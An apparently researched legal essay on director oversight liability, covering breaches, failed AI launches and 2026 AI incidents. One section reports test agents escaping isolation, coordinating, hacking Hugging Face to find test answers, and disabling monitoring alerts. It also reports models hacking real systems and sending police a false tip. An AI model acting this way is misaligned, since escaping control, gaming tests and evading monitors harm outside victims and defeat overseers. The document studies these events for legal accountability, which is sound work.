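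In February 2017 Marriott's chief information officer told the board that Starwood didn't require its hotels to follow the payment card industry's security standard or to encrypt card data from end to end. He also described plans to fix such gaps. The full board next heard about cybersecurity a year later.

Judge Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), writing that Marriott "was the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator." She thought that, in hindsight, the repair plan was "probably too slow". But the board had a working reporting system, and the warnings it received were about weak security, not illegal conduct. Card companies impose their security standard by contract, so falling short of it doesn't break a law. The fund listed many laws that Marriott might have violated, but had no evidence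 that the directors knew of any violation. The British fine did involve a binding law, but Will mentioned it only in a footnote because nothing suggested that the directors had knowingly let the company break it.

### SolarWinds and the missing law

The directors of SolarWinds did much less than Marriott's and still won. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon. After the company disclosed the attack in December 2020, its shares fell almost 40 percent.

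According to the shareholders, the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack. One committee received a single briefing, in February 2019, and didn't hold the follow-up it had planned. Until at least November 2019, the company used the password "solarwinds123".

This sounds a lot like Blue Bell. Judge Glasscock, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), even agreed that cybersecurity is mission-critical for companies that provide online services. But he dismissed the suit, for two main reasons:

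- Blue Bell had to obey food safety rules, while the SolarWinds shareholders couldn't point to a law that the company had broken. Their strongest authority was guidance from the SEC, which covered what companies tell investors about cybersecurity, not how they protect their networks.
- SolarWinds had made two genuine committees responsible for the risk. Their failure to report to the board looked "far from ideal" in hindsight, but Glasscock saw carelessness, not bad faith. Nobody had told the directors about the password.

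The second reason seems weak. A committee that hears about a mission-critical risk once in 26 months isn't doing much more than Blue Bell's board, which heard in 2014 that a sanitation audit had gone well. The absence of a law probably explains more of the difference between the two results.

Glasscock also doubted whether a crime by outsiders can be linked closely enough to a board to make directors liable, but he didn't have to decide the question. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his ruling for the reasons he gave, and its short order, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), left the question open.

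### Why an outsider's crime rarely shows bad faith

No company can stop every attack, and money spent on security can't be spent elsewhere. Unless a law sets a minimum, directors can decide how much protection to buy. A bad choice is usually negligence at worst, which most large companies' charters excuse. The SolarWinds shareholders said the company had cut its security spending, and Glasscock treated this as a business decision.

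Directors have no such freedom to break the law. A director who knows about an illegal fee and lets it continue, as the Regions directors allegedly did, is therefore in a much worse legal position than one who knows that the company's passwords are weak.

### What would make a breach claim stronger against an AI company?

Thieves could steal an AI company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its users' conversations. Three things could strengthen an oversight claim over such a theft.

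The EU's rules on model theft, or a specific promise in a California safety framework, could supply the binding security duty that the SolarWinds shareholders lacked. But the British case against Marriott also involved a binding law, so the shareholder would still have to show that the directors knew about the violation.

A regulator's order could give directors that knowledge, as the FTC's 2012 order did at Facebook. Suppose a regulator ordered an AI company to fix a specific weakness, the directors let the deadline pass to save money, and thieves then used that weakness to steal a model. A shareholder could sue over the directors' decision to disobey the order, and the fact that outsiders stole the model would matter much less.

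Repeated warnings to the board could also strengthen a claim. The Delaware Court of Chancery contrasted Marriott with two health care companies whose boards had allegedly let violations continue after repeated FDA warnings. Marriott's directors had heard about weaknesses together with plans to fix them, and had no reason to think managers weren't carrying out those plans. They would have had a reason if three reports in a row had described the same illegal gap and nobody could explain why it was still there. Even then, the 2026 Boeing ruling suggests the directors would be fairly safe from liability if they kept trying to fix it.

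Many states also require a company to notify the people affected by a breach without unreasonable delay, and the company, not the hackers, controls when it does so. Marriott's board learned about malware in September 2018, but investigators didn't find that the hackers had reached guests' personal data until November 19, and Marriott announced the breach eleven days later. Will saw no bad faith in that. A board would be much easier to sue if it knew hackers had stolen users' conversations but hid the theft until the company had finished raising money.

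None of this helps a company whose own AI agent breaks into someone else's system, because that company can't call itself the victim.

### Citigroup and the problem of hindsight

Failed products are even further from the usual oversight case, because there may be no crime at all. The leading authority is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). Citigroup had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, and it wrote off $18.1 billion for the last quarter of 2007 alone. Shareholders said the directors had ignored years of red flags, including the bankruptcies of several mortgage lenders and a 2005 newspaper column in which the economist Paul Krugman warned of a housing bubble.

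Chancellor Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. The supposed red flags were mostly public signs that the market was getting worse, and the shareholders were really complaining that the directors had misjudged a risk. He reasoned that banks make money by taking risks, and that a judge who already knows the result can hardly tell a bad decision from a good but unlucky one.

Suppose a new product has a 90 percent chance of earning $200 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $500 million. The average result is a gain of $130 million, so a large company should probably launch it. But if the launch fails, a judge who sees only that launch may think the directors were reckless.

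Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were helping the company. To overcome that presumption, a shareholder generally has to challenge how the directors made the decision, not whether it was wise.

Chandler did let one claim against Citigroup's directors proceed, about a multimillion-dollar package for the departing chief executive. He dismissed another claim that Citigroup had wasted money by buying its own shares at inflated prices. The dismissal is a bad sign for the similar buyback claims that Phil Rosen has brought against the leaders of Apple and Alphabet, although Rosen also alleges that those companies broke the law.

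### "Bad investments, not bad faith"

The court took the same approach in March 2026. B. Riley Financial, a Los Angeles investment bank, had put $216.5 million into a $2.6 billion buyout of Franchise Group, which owned chains such as The Vitamin Shoppe. B. Riley also had a loan of about $200 million to the investment firm of Franchise Group's founder, Brian Kahn. Three months after the deal closed, an executive at Prophecy Asset Management pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that hid $294 million in losses from investors, and press reports linked Kahn to the scheme. Franchise Group went bankrupt a year later, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million.

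The shareholder who sued had some evidence of a poor process. Franchise Group gave B. Riley new projections that cut its own expected 2023 earnings by nearly 30 percent. Three days later, the board discussed the buyout for just over an hour, using projections from January 2023. The directors approved the deal the day after that discussion.

In *Marchner v. Riley* (2026), Will, who had also decided the Marriott case, dismissed the suit in the Delaware Court of Chancery. She held that it wasn't enough to say the directors should have known about the problems. Weak earnings and risky loans were business risks, and the alleged fraud had happened at a company that B. Riley's directors had no duty to monitor. When the alleged fraud came to light, the directors hired two law firms, one after the other, to investigate. The law firm Sidley summed up the ruling in the title of its note, *Bad Investments,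 Not Bad Faith*.

Her point about other companies could matter in AI, where firms often invest in one another. Microsoft's directors, for example, could cite it against the shareholder who blames them for investing in OpenAI, though Microsoft isn't a Delaware company.

### A launch that fails

Suppose a company has 500 million shares worth $100 each. In March it releases an AI agent that does bookkeeping for small businesses, and the chief executive tells investors that the agent completes 95 percent of its tasks correctly. In internal tests, it had completed only 70 percent correctly. In June, after thousands of complaints, the company admits the real figure and withdraws the product. Its shares fall to $80, and the company loses $10 billion in market value.

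An oversight claim over the failed product is weak whether or not the directors saw the test results. If they saw the results and approved the launch, they took a business risk. If they didn't, the shareholder can argue that they should have asked, but no law required the agent to be accurate, and a similar argument failed against SolarWinds' directors. The claim would be much stronger if the agent had been filing false tax returns and the directors knew.

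Investors who bought shares between March and June could bring a securities class action instead. They would need to show that the chief executive made a false statement that mattered to investors, that he knew it was false or was severely reckless about the truth, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The gap between 95 and 70 percent is good evidence of the first point, and an email sending him the test results would be strong evidence of the second.

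If investors bought 50 million shares in that period and still held them in June, they would have lost up to $20 a share, or $1 billion in total. The damages might be half that if other bad news caused half of the fall.

These investors also avoid two obstacles in the derivative suit. They don't have to show demand futility, and the chief executive's knowledge usually counts as the company's, so it may not matter what the other directors knew. By contrast, Will held in the B. Riley case that even recklessness about public statements wouldn't make the directors disloyal.

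B. Riley's investors brought both a securities class action and a derivative suit. In December 2025 a federal court in California largely refused to dismiss the class action, which accused the company and its founder over what they had told investors about Kahn's involvement. The derivative suit failed three months later because the shareholder couldn't cast enough doubt on the outside directors.

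Still, class actions are far from certain to succeed. If the chief executive had said only that he was excited about the bookkeeping agent, or had given the true figure, investors would have had little to sue over, even though the product would have been just as bad. A federal judge dismissed the securities claims over Marriott's breach. Yim and colleagues report that investors suing over Boeing's statements suffered a major setback on appeal in August 2026.

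Directors who knowingly approve false statements breach their duty of loyalty, so derivative suits like those over DoubleVerify and CoreWeave aren't hopeless. But the shareholders will need to show which directors knew that the companies' statements were false, and the disappointing results won't be enough to show that.

### Apple's delayed Siri features

Investors and consumers have both sued Apple over problems with Siri, its voice assistant. In June 2024 Apple previewed two AI upgrades that would let Siri use personal context and understand what was on a user's screen. It promoted them with the iPhone 16 that autumn, then delayed them in March 2025. It was still working on them in February 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026).

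In the investor suit, *Tucker v. Apple*, shareholders accuse the company of overstating what Siri could do and misleading them about whether it was obeying a court order on App Store commissions. The plaintiffs' law firm BLB&G lists several alleged disclosures of the truth, including a June 2025 conference at which Apple said little about the delayed features. The shares fell by $2.47, or 1.2 percent. Apple has about 15 billion shares, so its market value fell by roughly $37 billion.

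Apple asked the judge to dismiss the case in February 2026. It argued that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, according to Channel Africa's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*. KTMC, another plaintiffs' firm, reported by late August that both sides had finished their written arguments, the latest reported step. The dispute over the Siri claims is mainly about what Apple knew when it made its announcements, not whether it managed its engineers well.

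In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle the consumer suit's claims of false advertising and unfair competition, according to Tsai's *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (2026). A judge gave preliminary approval in July, and customers have until December 21 to claim payments starting at about $25 a phone, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026).

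That settlement would be a better starting point for an oversight claim than the fall in the share price. Apple itself lost the money, the sum is larger than what Regions paid over its overdraft fees, and false advertising is illegal. But a shareholder would still have to connect the directors to the advertisements, and the case would again be about what Apple said.

### Safer statements, not safer systems

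A board worried about such suits can protect itself most easily by controlling what the company says. Lawyers can check launch speeches, executives can drop figures they can't support, and the company can publish longer lists of risks, but none of this makes the product work better. If the bookkeeping company had told everyone that its agent got 30 percent of tasks wrong, investors would have had no fraud claim, however much harm the agent did to its customers. Security is similar, since the SEC guidance the Delaware Court of Chancery considered in the SolarWinds case dealt with disclosure.

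There is some overlap, because a company can't describe its product accurately without testing it. A chief executive who wants to quote an accuracy figure has to ask for one, and may delay the launch after seeing it. This probably improves the features that companies advertise, but it does much less to fix weaknesses they don't want to discuss.

The need to prove knowledge or recklessness can discourage testing. An executive who sees a bad test result and then praises the product is easier to sue than one who never ordered the test. Investors can argue that not checking was reckless, but that is usually harder to prove than a lie.

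## What do the AI agent break-ins of 2026 show about incidents that resemble larger dangers?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did little damage, but OpenAI had lost control of its system and took more than a week to notice the break-in. People who worry about AI catastrophes fear the same failure in more powerful systems.

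Under Delaware's latest ruling on red flags, shareholders would probably lose an oversight suit over the break-in itself. The break-in could be more useful to them in a later suit over a worse event, as evidence that the board had been warned. Even then, directors who had tried to fix the problem would have a good defense.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of its product safeguards switched off. It meant most of the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they found ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test. Most of them already had the correct answer and gained nothing from the break-in. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring to check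 how they had found the answer, but it did not.

A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the activity. California later said that about 700 agents were involved and that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details for its internal messaging. Hugging Face says they accessed five customer datasets. The agents also took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

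The warning signs began weeks earlier:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents crash an internal service, but the leaders in charge don't know what the team saw in May |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
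| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI already had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run that software on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it uses now would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

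It is unclear who noticed the attack first. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The difference could matter in court, because directors could use an alert from the company's own systems as evidence that its monitoring worked. In both accounts, Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible.

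### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real, and found no attempt to hide what they had done.

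Meta and Google confirmed incidents too, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Some incidents were closer to a nuisance than an attack. A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

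### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in a San Francisco court. He calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and says it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The first page of his complaint lists those two laws but not SB 53.

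Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but knew they were dangerous and removed their safeguards. He says the company broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. He also cites OpenAI's report in early October, after the attack, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

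*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. By Bonta's count, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. He accuses it of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of the full set.

Bonta wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted each customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation.

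OpenAI says Bonta seems to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four nonprofits had sued on November 12. According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), they want to stop the development of advanced AI systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but they ask only for a court order, not money.

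In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits list incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and then quote the developers' leaders on the dangers of AI. Anthropic, for example, told prospective investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

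### What a shareholder could take from the two suits

The state and the nonprofits are suing companies, not directors, and they aren't trying to recover money for those companies, so neither case is a derivative suit. But either case could help a shareholder who later sues a board.

The California case could help in three ways:

- **Loss:** Anything that OpenAI pays to the state is a loss that a shareholder could ask the directors to repay.
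- **Evidence:** Bonta can demand emails and internal reports, while a shareholder can ordinarily expect only formal board documents. If more than 80 incidents came to light, someone at OpenAI kept count, and a shareholder would want to know whether the board ever saw the number. Fifteen states have also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.
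- **A binding duty:** If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor its tests, directors who knowingly let the company disobey would be in the same position as Facebook's directors were after the FTC's 2012 order.

The nonprofits' case is less useful for now because it doesn't ask for damages. An order to stop developing advanced AI would do far more financial harm than a fine, but a judge may hesitate to issue one. The suit does cover Meta and Google, and because shares in Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, trade publicly, it would be easier to find a shareholder to sue their boards than to find one to sue OpenAI's. The suit also collects statements that show what the companies knew. A majority of a company's directors must sign the kind of filing in which Anthropic described the insurance problem, so those directors could hardly deny having heard of catastrophic risk. But a general statement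 that AI might cause a disaster isn't a warning that something is wrong at their own company.

Early victories for the state or the nonprofits might not help much. Before Zurn ruled in the second Boeing case, a federal judge had refused to dismiss investors' claims about Boeing's safety statements. Yim and colleagues explain that Zurn gave that decision little weight because it concerned what Boeing had said, not how the directors had overseen the company, which was the issue in her case. A ruling that OpenAI misled the public would likewise not address how its directors had overseen the company.

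### Why the break-ins are precursor incidents

A precursor incident is a lesser incident with the same underlying cause as a possible catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody and caused no known loss close to $1 billion, so it was far below SB 53's threshold. But harm aside, the conduct fits the law's definition quite well, because the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control.

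The harm was small partly by luck. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find test answers there. If they had looked for the answers on a hospital's network, the same failure could have put patients at risk.

There are good reasons to be cautious about generalizing from the incident. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards, and it later found that its normal product settings could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same test. Some agents also identified the others' behavior as wrong and refused to take part. And cheating on a test is a narrow aim that doesn't suggest the agents would have tried to hurt anyone.

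These points are more reassuring about OpenAI's products than about its research. Companies test their most capable models before release, sometimes without the usual safeguards, so an accident with an unreleased model would probably happen under similar conditions, and good safeguards on ChatGPT wouldn't prevent it. The incident is therefore a useful warning about how well OpenAI controlled its tests, but much weaker evidence of how bad a future failure would be.

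### The two Boeing rulings

Boeing's directors faced two oversight suits over the safety of the same model of plane, and Zurn decided both. The first followed the crashes of 2018 and 2019, which involved the same flight-control software and killed 346 people. In 2021 she let the claims against the directors proceed. The board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). She also let the shareholders argue that the directors had ignored the warning from the first crash in the months before the second.

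That part of the 2021 ruling is the best precedent for treating one incident as a warning of another, though the first crash was itself a disaster.

By the time a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the board had two committees overseeing safety, partly because of the settlement of the first suit. That left the shareholders with only the red-flags claim that Zurn dismissed in August 2026. As Yim and colleagues set out her test, a warning is a red flag only if it meets four conditions:

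1. The directors actually saw it.
2. It showed so clearly that the company was breaking the law or heading for a corporate trauma that ignoring it would imply a conscious disregard of duty.
3. It suggested misconduct similar enough to what caused the later harm.
4. It concerned more than the routine business risks that directors manage.

The directors must also have consciously ignored it, as Debevoise notes.

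Most of the warnings at Boeing failed to meet at least one condition. The board knew that federal regulators had opened investigations into missing records, but the shareholders couldn't show that it knew exactly what they were about. Inexperienced workers and defective supplies were business risks. Reports of objects left inside planes had nothing to do with the missing bolts.

The closest match was a problem with manufacturing records. In 2022 and 2023, the board learned that workers had for years broken the rules on certifying finished steps and recording when they removed parts. The workers who took out the four bolts also didn't record the removal. Zurn still saw no need for the board to step in, because managers were working on the problem and reporting their progress. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, describe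 such warnings as "yellow flags" at most. Their law firm represented Boeing, but their description seems a fair reading of the ruling.

The shareholders also said that the directors had put profit first by setting production targets that Boeing couldn't meet safely. According to Larkin, Bookout and Bannon's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, Zurn pointed out that the board had agreed to slow production to protect safety and quality.

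### A suit over the break-ins themselves

If an OpenAI shareholder sued the directors over the Hugging Face break-in, the best early warning to cite would be the unauthorized activity that an OpenAI team saw in late May.

The directors probably didn't see it. If the leaders handling the July 5 security incident didn't know about it, the board is unlikely to have known. There may have been another warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had paused a different unreleased model after it escaped a test and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI disclosed that incident only on July 20, and it isn't publicly known when the directors heard about it.

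The warning may not have been clear enough. The team could see that agents had broken OpenAI's rules, but breaking a company's rules isn't necessarily illegal. The warning would be clearer if Bonta could show that agents were already misusing outsiders' systems and that OpenAI knew.

The May incident was similar to the later harm. Agents reached the internet without permission in May, and in July they used unauthorized internet access to attack Hugging Face.

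The most debatable condition is whether the incident was more than a business risk. OpenAI weakened the safeguards to learn how dangerous its models could be, which is a reasonable goal for a developer, and directors usually get to decide how much risk to accept in such a test. The shareholder would answer that hacking is illegal and that no board may accept illegal conduct as part of research. But hacking laws generally require intent, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. If California won its case, the shareholder would have a clearer violation to cite.

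The red-flags claim would probably fail because the warning never reached the board, but that same fact makes a reporting-system claim look more promising. The shareholder could ask whether any rule required staff to tell the board's Safety and Security Committee when agents escaped during a test. The lack of such a rule helped the plaintiff in the Teligent case. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate concerns, which suggests that the old ones weren't good enough. But SolarWinds' directors won even though their committee had discussed cybersecurity once in 26 months, so OpenAI's directors would have a decent defense if their committee met regularly.

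Proving the loss would also be difficult. OpenAI says its response has led to significant costs and delays in its research, but the delays would be hard to price. Few lawyers would find the case worth bringing until California or someone else wins money from OpenAI.

### A suit over something worse

Suppose instead that in 2027 OpenAI's agents escape another test and shut down computer systems at several hospitals, and 60 patients die. OpenAI pays billions of dollars to their families, and a shareholder sues the directors for ignoring the Hugging Face break-in.

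The shareholder could now easily show that at least some directors had seen the warning. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its review of the break-in and receiving regular briefings on the new controls.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and wrote that current models could cause more incidents in which people lose control of them. The company's lawyers would therefore find it hard to argue that the directors had no reason to expect another incident.

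Similarity would depend on what happened next. The hospital attack would be a close match, but other disasters would not be. These are rough guesses based on the 2026 Boeing ruling:

| Later event | What it has in common with the Hugging Face break-in | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escape a test and attack hospitals | Agents escape a test and attack outsiders | Strong |
| A customer's agent attacks another company | An agent attacks outsiders, but while using normal product safeguards | Arguable |
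| Criminals steal a model and use it for hacking | The model can hack, but people direct it | Weak |
| A terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon | Both involve a dangerous ability | Very weak |

Much would depend on how broadly the judge described the failure. A warning that "OpenAI can't control its agents" would cover many possible disasters, but a warning that agents could exploit a specific flaw in one piece of software would cover almost none, since OpenAI has fixed that flaw. In the second Boeing case, two earlier crashes of the same model of plane did little to help shareholders, because those crashes involved software and the 2024 accident involved missing bolts. Lawyers for OpenAI's directors would look for a similar difference.

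The directors could still argue that how much to spend on containing agents was a business decision. That argument would be weaker if OpenAI had broken a promise in its SB 53 safety framework or violated a court order in the California case.

The strongest defense for OpenAI's directors would be that they didn't ignore the warning. The company paused some of its training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and extended its monitoring to more tests. For the most severe alerts, it told staff to stop the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Boeing's directors won with a similar record, even though their efforts hadn't solved the company's problems. If OpenAI's new safeguards failed despite an honest effort, its directors would probably win too.

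The shareholder would need evidence that the effort wasn't honest. For example, the minutes might show that managers told the directors the new safeguards weren't ready, and that the directors restarted the training run anyway to keep up with a competitor. That would look more like the Regions case. The October discovery that agents could disable monitoring could also help the shareholder, because it was a warning about the safeguards themselves. If the directors heard about the problem and never asked whether anyone had fixed it, the case against them would be stronger.

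Both sides could use the 80 incidents. The shareholder would say that no board could hear about 80 losses of control and still believe its safeguards worked. The directors would reply that most of the incidents did little harm and that regular reports showed the system was catching them. The 2026 ruling makes this reply uncomfortably strong, since Boeing's board also received years of reports about the same violations.

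## Would fear of suits over lesser incidents lead boards to watch for catastrophe?

Fear of such suits would probably lead boards to watch for some catastrophes but not others. A board that fears a suit over AI agents escaping from a test has a reason to control the company's agents better, which would also make a far worse escape less likely. But if the board fears a suit over pirated books, its reason is to keep better track of training data, which would do almost nothing to prevent a disaster. That work could make a disaster more likely if the directors would otherwise have spent the time on catastrophic risk.

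### Displacement and spillover

The argument that suits draw attention away from catastrophe, or the displacement argument, has four premises:

1. Directors have limited time for safety.
2. They spend more of it on the risks they expect shareholders to sue over.
3. Most suits follow lesser incidents.
4. Work on those incidents does little to prevent a catastrophe.

If all four are true, a board that fears suits spends less time on catastrophic risk than it otherwise would.

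The spillover argument reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. Fear of suits makes directors spend more time on safety overall.
2. Lesser incidents and catastrophes often have the same causes, so the same controls and reporting lines guard against both.
3. Better controls help prevent a catastrophe even if the directors were thinking only about lawsuits when they improved them.

Both sides can accept that most suits follow lesser incidents. They disagree about whether suits increase the time directors spend on safety or only redirect it, and about how much the controls for lesser incidents overlap with those for catastrophe.

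Both arguments also assume that directors take the threat seriously. Insurers usually pay the settlements, so the money may not worry directors much. But *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites studies which found that damage to a company's reputation from a lawsuit deters the company more than the financial penalty. If directors don't care about their own reputations either, suits will cause neither displacement nor spillover.

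### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a well-known economic model of this problem, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

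In a simplified version with two tasks, the employer sees an imperfect measure of the results of each task, x₁ and x₂, and pays the worker:

wage = fixed pay + (b₁ × x₁) + (b₂ × x₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the bonus rates for the two tasks. An hour of work is equally tiring on either task, so how tired the worker gets depends only on her total hours. If an hour produces the same measured result on both tasks, she will spend it on the task with the higher bonus rate. When nobody can measure the second task, b₂ has to be zero, and any bonus on the first task leads her to shift time to it from the second.

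The employer may then do best by paying a fixed wage and no bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that it can help to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another.

The threat of a suit gives a board an incentive to prevent lesser incidents. These are common and cost the company money, so a board's success at preventing them is fairly easy to measure. It is almost impossible to measure how well a board prevents catastrophes, because a board that has had none may have been careful or just lucky.

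Courts judge what directors did as well as what happened, and minutes can show how much time a board spent on catastrophic risk. But shareholders normally sue only after an incident has cost the company money, and the court then looks at how the board handled the risk behind that incident. For example, good minutes about biological weapons won't help directors in a suit over a privacy fine.

Two possible remedies follow from the model. Lawmakers could make suits over lesser incidents harder to win, but boards would then have less reason to prevent those incidents, which also hurt people. Or a board could give catastrophic risk to a separate committee that doesn't handle copyright and privacy problems. That would protect some time for the subject, but the committee's members would still sit on the full board and share its worries about lawsuits.

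### Ten hours of a board's time

Suppose a board has ten hours a year to oversee two risks. One is a lesser incident with a 60 percent chance of happening that would cost $100 million, so the expected harm is $60 million. The other is a catastrophe with a 0.4 percent chance of happening that would cost $60 billion, so the expected harm is $240 million. These figures are invented and include everyone's losses, not just the company's.

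Each hour the board spends on a risk reduces it, but by less than the hour before:

remaining harm = starting harm ÷ (1 + hours)

One hour therefore halves the expected harm, and four hours cut it to a fifth.

If the two risks have separate controls, an hour spent on one does nothing to reduce the other. When the board spends five hours on each, the remaining expected harm is $10 million from the lesser incident and $40 million from the catastrophe. If fear of suits leads the board to spend nine hours on the lesser incident and one on the catastrophe, the expected harm from the lesser incident falls to $6 million, but the expected harm from the catastrophe rises to $120 million. The directors are then less likely to face a suit, but the total expected harm has risen from $50 million to $126 million.

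Next, suppose the two risks share some controls, so that each hour spent on one counts as half an hour on the other. The board's nine hours on the lesser incident then add 4.5 hours to the one hour it spends directly on the catastrophe, for a total of 5.5. The catastrophic harm falls from $120 million to $37 million.

The table gives the results for these cases and for a board that starts with less time. In each sum, the harm from the lesser incident comes first.

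| Hours on lesser incident | Hours on catastrophe | Remaining harm, separate controls | Remaining harm, shared controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $10m + $40m = $50m | $7m + $28m = $35m |
| 9 | 1 | $6m + $120m = $126m | $6m + $37m = $43m |
| 2 | 2 | $20m + $80m = $100m | $15m + $60m = $75m |
| 8 | 2 | $7m + $80m = $87m | $6m + $34m = $40m |

Shared controls prevent most, but not all, of the damage from displacement. Even with them, moving four hours from the catastrophe to the lesser incident raises the catastrophe's expected harm from $28 million to $37 million. Expected harm rises in this way for any board with a fixed number of hours, unless an hour spent on the lesser incident does as much to prevent the catastrophe as an hour spent on the catastrophe itself.

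Spillover therefore requires both extra board time and shared controls. In the last two rows, a board that used to spend only two hours on each risk adds six hours on the lesser incident because it fears a suit. The catastrophic harm stays at $80 million if the controls are separate, but falls from $60 million to $34 million if they are shared.

In this example, fear of suits helps most at a company whose board had neglected safety, and does the most harm where directors were already working hard on catastrophic risk and have no time to spare.

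### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

The law could reward work on catastrophic risk more directly. Ordinary damages don't do this well, because a company can't pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has less than $1 trillion in assets and can release a model in two ways. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. If the developer must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, it loses everything in either disaster and has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

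In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes awarding punitive damages, on top of compensation, to victims of smaller AI injuries that are connected to a catastrophic risk. The amount would reflect the catastrophic harm that the company had risked, so the company would pay for the risk before any catastrophe happened.

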